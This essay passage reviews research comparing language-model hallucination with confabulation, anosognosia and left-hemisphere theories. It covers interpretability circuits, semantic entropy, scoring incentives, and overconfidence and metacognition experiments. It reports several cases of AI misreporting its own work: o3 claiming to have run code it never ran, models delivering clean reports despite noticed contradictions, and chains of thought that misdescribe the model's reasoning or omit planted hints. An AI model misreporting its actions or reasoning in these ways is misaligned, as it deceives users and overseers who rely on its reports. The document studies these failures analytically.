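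AI is also probably not sealed inside its own system. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that some tools built on language models look up and cite outside sources, and that newer models take in images and sound. McGilchrist could reply that a web page or a photograph is only another representation of the world. That may be so, but it would apply to everything a computer does, so it can't explain why a model gets one birthday right and another wrong.

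He credits the right hemisphere with humour, metaphor and understanding what a remark means in context, so a left hemisphere working alone should be bad at these things. Yet de Boer and colleagues note that some models have become better at handling irony and sarcasm. If a model has some of the strengths of each hemisphere, calling it a left hemisphere does not predict much about its errors.

Hugh Brosnahan, a doctoral candidate in bioethics at the University of Otago, makes the connection that McGilchrist does not. He wrote *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence* after many people had found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. In his view, AI left to itself tends towards delusion and confabulation, like an isolated left hemisphere. He argues that people can model the mind only by representing it, abstracting from it and making it explicit, and that every model inherits the left hemisphere's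 limits because these are all left-hemisphere tasks. But developers did not make explicit what a language model should learn. They gave it text and a training procedure, and it learned a great deal that they could not have written down. One disappointing release is also poor evidence about what machines can ever do.

The psychologist W. Keith Campbell makes the comparison more casually, as an analogy that popped into his head. In *Intelligence, Large Language Models, and the Left Hemisphere*, he says that talking to a language model is like talking to "a disembodied left hemisphere", meaning that it tells clever stories with no necessary tie to reality. He mentions both Gazzaniga and McGilchrist. When he tried the analogy on a chatbot, it called him a genius. He told it to stop, and it replied that the analogy was decent but only an analogy. Campbell also observes that a model will switch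 to another theoretical viewpoint as soon as he asks, whereas the function of the left hemisphere in Ramachandran's account is to hold on to one story.

### Who actually compares models with anosognosia

None of these writers applies the word anosognosia to AI. Smith and colleagues come closest when they mention patients' lack of awareness of their deficits. A web essay, *why large language models cannot stop confabulating*, makes the comparison by name. It argues that a model lacks the right hemisphere's direct contact with the world, writes with the same confidence whether or not it has grounds, and "cannot be made to know" what it does not know. The last point overstates the likeness, because most patients recover awareness within weeks, and one did so on watching a video. Researchers can test the claim about confidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

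Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, use the term to mean unawareness of damage, which is closer to its medical meaning. They studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, and can make its answers worse. They asked four models whether they were quantized, and none answered reliably. But a simple classifier using the models' internal activity distinguished the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions almost perfectly. The information was inside the models but did not reach their answers, much as Ramachandran suspected of his patients.

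Izawa and colleagues also showed the models their own earlier answers, as an equivalent of the video replay, but this didn't help. The test was harder than the patient's, though, because the video showed a motionless arm, while the answers contained hardly any trace of the quantization. A classifier trained on the answers was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A model's failure to detect its own quantization is also different from making false statements about other subjects, such as a person's birthday, so these results do not bear directly on hallucination.

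### A likeness in behaviour

Many writers accept the word "confabulation" without comparing models to brain hemispheres. Wiest and Turnbull argued for the term in the medical journal NEJM AI. According to the journal's summary, reposted by Lightnews (2025), "hallucination" implies conscious perception, whereas a model's errors are active fabrications. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the same journal, agreed and proposed separating ordinary from delusional confabulation. The distinction is useful here because denial of paralysis persists despite plain evidence and so is presumably delusional, while a wrong date that a chatbot drops as soon as somebody corrects it looks more ordinary.

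De Boer and colleagues, who are psychiatric researchers, compare how people and models behave rather than the mechanisms behind the behaviour. Both fill gaps with something coherent. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both may answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Both are also open to suggestion. Witnesses who hear that two cars "smashed" into each other may remember broken glass that was never there, and a model asked to explain why vaccines cause autism is more likely to accept the premise. If an error was already in the training text, de Boer and colleagues consider the model misinformed rather than confabulating.

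They call the underlying mechanisms "fundamentally different". Human confabulation involves failures to keep track of where a memory came from, or to judge whether it is plausible, while a model produces likely text from patterns it learned in training. They repeat Smith and colleagues' suggestion about the right hemisphere and say that something similar may happen in models, but they offer no new evidence. They make more use of a theory from memory research, in which an "editor" compares what a person recalls with earlier memories and with the task at hand. This theory does not depend on which side of the brain does the editing, and neither do their suggested remedies, which are all editors of a kind, such as looking up sources, having a second model criticise the first, or measuring how uncertain the model is.

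Others object even to "confabulation". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, criticise it, along with "hallucination" and "bullshitting", as a metaphor that can get in the way of understanding the mistakes. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, says that a model with a false output is wrong rather than sick. Nothing inside it has broken, and it is producing likely text exactly as it does when the output is true.

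Defenders of the analogy can answer that they mean a missing function, not an injury. But the difference still affects the remedy. A stroke patient had a working check before the stroke and often regains awareness of the deficit with time, whereas a model that never acquired a check will not develop one on its own, so its developers have to train it in or add it from outside.

Fair Observer's *AI’s Touching Humility vs. Its Creators’ Arrogant Hubris* (2025) describes another difference, which is that AI typically lacks the "delusional insistence" McGilchrist attributes to the left hemisphere. When the columnist put this to ChatGPT, it replied that language models do show a sometimes overconfident insistence on their own consistency, though a chatbot's description of chatbots is weak evidence either way. Unlike the columnist, Hargadon (2026) argues in *Hallucinating a Self* that models defend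 their errors just as people do, because they learned from text that people had already shaped into stories and arguments.

Campbell's chatbot backed down as soon as he objected, while Mrs. M. went on to say that the arm was her son's. But a chatbot that abandons a right answer as readily as a wrong one has not checked either against the evidence. It may lack an anomaly detector, as Ramachandran's patients supposedly did, and differ from them only in backing down more easily.

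### Guesses that training rewards

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, introduced many readers to Ramachandran's account in 2009. He described the left hemisphere as an apologist for whatever theory it currently held, and asked whether the patients were as unable to change their minds about other things as they were about their disabilities. His 2026 explanation of language models' falsehoods does not involve hemispheres.

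In the Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander compares a language model to a student taking an exam. A student who has no idea who invented the cotton gin might write "Thomas Edison", a reasonable guess for any question about an inventor. Hardly any student would invent a whole essay about Edison's cotton gin, complete with a fictitious historian, because a one-in-a-million chance of a better grade is not worth the embarrassment. Embarrassment doesn't deter a model. In training it must always predict something, correct predictions are reinforced, and abstaining is never rewarded, so it learns to guess however poor the odds. Alexander concludes that we should instead be puzzled that models ever admit ignorance, which he explains by saying that companies later train them to guess less, down to a level the companies consider acceptable.

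The exam comparison fits next-word training only loosely, because that training scores the probabilities a model gives to the possible words. The model can divide probability among several words without committing to Edison. The comparison fits later training better, when a grader marks whole answers and may give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake.

The main rival to the left-hemisphere explanation is that models guess because training does not penalize wrong guesses. It has the advantage of starting from how developers actually make the models. It does not fit the patients in the candy experiment, who were not trying to get the best expected prize. They kept losing candy because of their false belief, whereas a model is not penalized in training for inventing a date, and the date is occasionally right.

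Alexander goes further and says the model knows its guess is probably wrong. He cites researchers who found that internal features related to deception were active while a model was making something up. This is the weakest part of the argument. A feature that researchers associate with deception might also respond to fiction or role-play, and its activity does not show that the model has estimated its chance of being right. If Alexander is right, though, the model's condition is nearly the opposite of anosognosia, because the model has information about the error and answers anyway.

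*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes something similar in AI systems in which a coordinating program directs models to look for defects. In some runs, the models noted a contradiction but still delivered a clean-looking report. In a single-agent setup, the same models had reported such contradictions. The paper rejects the term anosognosia because the models had recognised the defect. It prefers anosodiaphoria, the clinical word for patients who know about their disability but are unconcerned by it. It says it is not suggesting that a model has a damaged right hemisphere or feelings.

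The two explanations lead to different remedies. If models make things up because they are rewarded for guessing, changing how developers score answers should reduce the guessing without any new component, whereas a missing check would have to be added. In practice, the remedies may overlap, because a model can learn to decline the right questions only if something inside it distinguishes what it is likely to get right from what it is not. Training it to act on that signal would amount to giving it a check.

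### Explanations of their own reasoning

Researchers also apply Gazzaniga's interpreter to what models write about themselves. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that these steps often misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In one case they discuss, researchers traced how a small Anthropic model added 36 and 59. The model combined a kind of remembered table for numbers of about that size with some exact calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In other tests, researchers slipped an answer into the question. The models usually adopted it and wrote justifications, most of which did not mention the hint.

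This is much like the patient who said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Barez and colleagues make the same comparison, but call it speculative and warn against treating models as human. They also cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that ordinary people often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their choices. People can therefore explain their own behaviour falsely without a missing or damaged right hemisphere.

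The philosopher Kristina Šekrst develops the comparison in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). She discusses experiments in which researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Some models could identify the concept, but models also confidently reported concepts nobody had planted. Šekrst likens this mixture of occasional access to internal states and fluent invention to the left-hemisphere interpreter. Her main interest is consciousness, which some theories hold depends partly on a story people tell about themselves without seeing its real causes. If those theories are right, training models to report their workings accurately would remove one of the features that made them candidates for consciousness.

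The parallel is limited because Gazzaniga's patient had already pointed to the shovel when he explained it, so the explanation could not have affected his choice. A chain of thought usually comes before the answer, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that on hard problems the model may need the written steps to get there. In that case some of the text is real working and some may be confabulated, and a reader can't easily tell them apart. Barez and colleagues still hold models to a stricter standard than people, partly because researchers are free to inspect a model's internal activity but not a person's thoughts.

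The interpreter comparison also covers a different kind of error from the one Smith and colleagues wanted to explain. Gazzaniga's patient gave a wrong explanation of why he had picked the shovel, and the model that correctly added 36 and 59 gave a wrong explanation of how it had done so. A model that gives the wrong birthday for a stranger makes an error about the stranger, and could do so without explaining its own behavior.

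## Experiments on language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism inside a language model that can stop an invented answer from reaching the user. A model that resembled a left hemisphere without its check should have no such mechanism. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, by building an approximate copy of it out of 30 million features. A feature is a unit of internal activity that often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or an unfamiliar name. They traced which features produced an answer in the copy, then strengthened or suppressed those features in the original model to see whether its answer changed.

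One test used a name unfamiliar to the model, Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave the model the bare phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it produced "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question, its answer was an apology for finding no record of him. The outputs differ because Anthropic later trained the model to avoid such guesses when it acts as an assistant.

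Any question from a user appears to activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. An unfamiliar name, such as Batkin, activates them further. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that respond to known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers a question about Jordan's sport with "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty.

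This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. It declined without any intervention when asked the same about Josh Batson, a researcher on the project who is less well known than Karpathy. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found internal features that detect whether a model recognises a person or thing.

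Haiku therefore has a check, but it differs from Ramachandran's anomaly detector, which compares a story with the evidence. Haiku's circuit can act before there is any story, and it responds to whether the name is familiar rather than whether the answer is right. Haiku, as an assistant, also declines to answer until something suppresses the refusal, whereas Ramachandran's left hemisphere explains things away until something stops it.

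The circuit is only part of the explanation. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be far stronger than the model's natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

### Answers that change when the question is repeated

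The patients in the candy experiment varied their excuses but kept the same underlying belief. A language model's false answers are often much less stable. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answers depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to choose the words.

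Their method uses this instability to detect errors. It samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. In the simplest version, this is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings has an entropy of 1 (using base-2 logarithms), and the entropy rises as the answers scatter further.

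Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open models from 2023. When a wrong answer and a right one were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher entropy about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for a cruder measure that also counted differences in wording, and chance would give 50%. The method cannot detect errors that a model repeats consistently, which are more like the patients' beliefs. A model may repeat an error, for instance, because it learned a common misconception from its training text.

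Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, studied how errors respond to rewording. They asked a model each question in 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and the randomness settings. Some wrong answers became right under at least one of these conditions, and they call these errors semantic illusions, after the question about Moses and the Ark. Others stayed wrong throughout, without the model ever expressing doubt, and they call these confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, since their sotorasib example would count as a semantic illusion here.

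The persistent errors are better candidates for a comparison with anosognosia, but they may still not be fixed beliefs. A model can give a different wrong date each time and never give the right one. Kim and colleagues suspect that the model lacks the relevant fact or cannot retrieve it, which would make it more like Gazzaniga's split-brain patient than like Mrs. M. The semantic illusions have a parallel in the patients who judged their ability to walk more accurately when the question was about the examiner. In both cases the information was available, but whether it was used in the answer depended on how the question was worded. For a typical semantic illusion, though, only 17% of the paraphrases worked on one of the two models tested and 13% on the other.

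### Scoring that rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Their two-stage explanation of such answers does not assume that the model is missing a component.

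The first stage concerns the original training on text. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fitted to a large body of text will generally produce some false statements, even if the text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a judge of statements, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then imagine testing this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half plausible errors. The judge's mistakes put a floor under the model's own errors:

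share of false statements ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ, which they argue is small after this training, measures how badly calibrated the model is. V/E is also small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell the right date from the others must therefore often produce a wrong one. The minimum error rate can be estimated from the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

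A model that always abstained would make no such errors, but it would be a poor model of text. Later training could teach a model to abstain on the right questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because developers tune their models to do well on popular tests. Nine of the ten tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right about a date. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess is worth 0.1 points on average and abstaining is worth 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points, and the model should abstain. With a chance *p* of being right, the model should answer only if *p* − 3(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* must be above 75%. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when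 the model's confidence exceeds *t*. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main tests and stating the threshold in the instructions. Their paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues' proof about incentives makes Alexander's argument about shameless guessing more precise. But it does not measure how many of a model's errors the incentives cause, and they did not train a model under the new scoring to find out.

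Scores have improved quickly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test launched in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero on a scale from −100 to 100. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the best score in late 2026 was 54, by Gemini 4 Carbon. The questions had become harder by then, because the company had removed those that most models could answer.

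Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, got 4 wrong and refused 36, its rate would be 10%, or 4 out of 40. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and Carbon had 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of the questions right, but did not have one of the three lowest hallucination rates. A model could reach a rate of 0% by refusing every question, so Carbon's rate is more informative than Argon's because Carbon also had the best overall score.

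These figures are hard to reconcile with a model that makes up an answer whenever it lacks one. They don't show what Google changed, so it is unclear from them whether the improvement came from better incentives or a better internal check.

### Learning from failure

In the study by Marcel's group, patients with right-hemisphere damage still overrated themselves after failing at a task. Trent Cash and colleagues published a similar test of people and four chatbots in 2025, which Bittel describes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. It covered trivia, predictions about football games and the Academy Awards, and a game of identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both groups were too confident beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates towards their real scores, while the chatbots tended to become more overconfident.

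Gemini's results on the sketches were the most extreme. On average, it predicted that it would identify 10.03 out of 20, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. Few results from a language model look more like anosognosia. But ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did, and Anthropic's Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other models. Cash and colleagues had also collected their data over two years, so some of the models were already old.

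In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) told the models explicitly when they had failed. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row and repeated this 512 times with different contracts. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. They chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The record of earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt.

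GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut back to accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also learned to earn much more, mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and became only slightly better at telling which ones they could do. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, despite having failed half the time.

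GPT 4.1 resembles a patient who has repeatedly failed to tie a shoelace and tries again. The Sonnet models do not, and they are language models too, so generating likely text cannot by itself explain the fault. The Sonnet models improved only within the conversation, because the experiment did not alter them.

In a second experiment, models worked on longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate after every step. All the Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, even though Sonnet models had learned well from the contracts. One possible reason is that each contract ended with a clear result, whereas nobody told the models during a task that it was going badly. Patients in the riddle game also did better when the evidence was conclusive.

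### Choices as evidence of confidence

A model may have information about its own abilities that it does not express when asked for a percentage. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore inferred confidence from a model's choices, as Ramachandran did in his candy test. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers for its team as possible. It either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen.

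Ackerman measured the correlation between the models' decisions and whether they had earlier answered the same questions correctly, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1, and the highest across 17 models was 0.3. For models whose answer probabilities were available, he also compared their decisions with how evenly those probabilities were spread, and the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better. Some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, which Ackerman thinks may be a habit from later training. If so, the game would underestimate what those models can detect about themselves.

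A model might predict moderately well which questions it can answer by recognising which are hard for language models in general. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this by asking 20 models whether they could solve each problem in six sets, then looking at the problems on which one model said yes and another said no. If the models were assessing themselves, the one that said yes should have done better, but it did not once the researchers allowed for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were difficult and differed in how readily they said yes. Claude's self-assessments matched Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own.

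In mathematics, the models trained to reason step by step tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could. This may be a useful way for a model to check its work, but the model is not predicting its ability in advance, so mathematics is not the exception it first appeared to be.

Ackerman's controls did not include the difficulty of each question for other models, so the shared sense of difficulty may explain part of his result. That sense could still help a model decide when to abstain, because the model will probably get wrong the questions that most models get wrong. It would not help a model detect a fault peculiar to itself. A patient's paralysis is a fault of this kind, and knowing how well most people can clap would not help Mrs. M. recognize hers.

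Moran and Whiting also found that the reasoning a model wrote before its yes-or-no verdict could contain information that the verdict did not use. On three of the six sets of problems, a simple statistical program that read only surface features of that reasoning predicted success better than the model's verdict did. Izawa and colleagues similarly found that a classifier detected quantization that the models could not report. Both results fit Ramachandran's suspicion that the patients still had information about the arm, but even when a program can extract information from a model, the model may not have been able to use it.

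### Reports of actions that never happened

The research organisation Transluce reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code that it had not run. This error is closer to anosognosia than getting a birthday wrong is, because the model's false statement is about its own actions. Ramachandran's patient made the same kind of claim when she said she had tied her shoelace "with both hands".

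Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is a milder case. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between its account and its method to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned its method of adding because that method produced right answers, and nothing in training made the explanation match the method.

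People who describe a program's output have usually run the program, so a model that imitates such descriptions could learn to say it ran the program whether or not it did. On the motor theory of anosognosia, a patient's false report of movement starts with a real intention to move, whereas a model can report running a program without having sent any command to run one.

### Predicting activity in the left hemisphere

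Brain scans offer a more literal test of whether language models resemble the left hemisphere. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) used brain scans of 49 English speakers listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They gave the same text to a language model, OLMo-2, and tested how well its internal activity predicted activity in each part of the listeners' brains. They repeated this with ten versions of the model saved at different points in training.

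As training went on, the predictions became better for the left hemisphere than for the right. The change came at about the same time as the model learned grammar, which the researchers tested with pairs such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" The change did not follow the model's progress in arithmetic, world knowledge or reasoning. The researchers found the same pattern with two models from another family, and with French and Chinese listeners.

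This is a real likeness to the left hemisphere, but the left hemisphere is dominant for language in most people, so a model that has learned grammar should predict its activity better. The listeners were following a story, and the study did not examine false beliefs or how people correct them. If the likeness explained hallucination, it should be related to what the model knows. Instead, it developed with the ability to write well-formed sentences, which a model needs for true and false answers alike.
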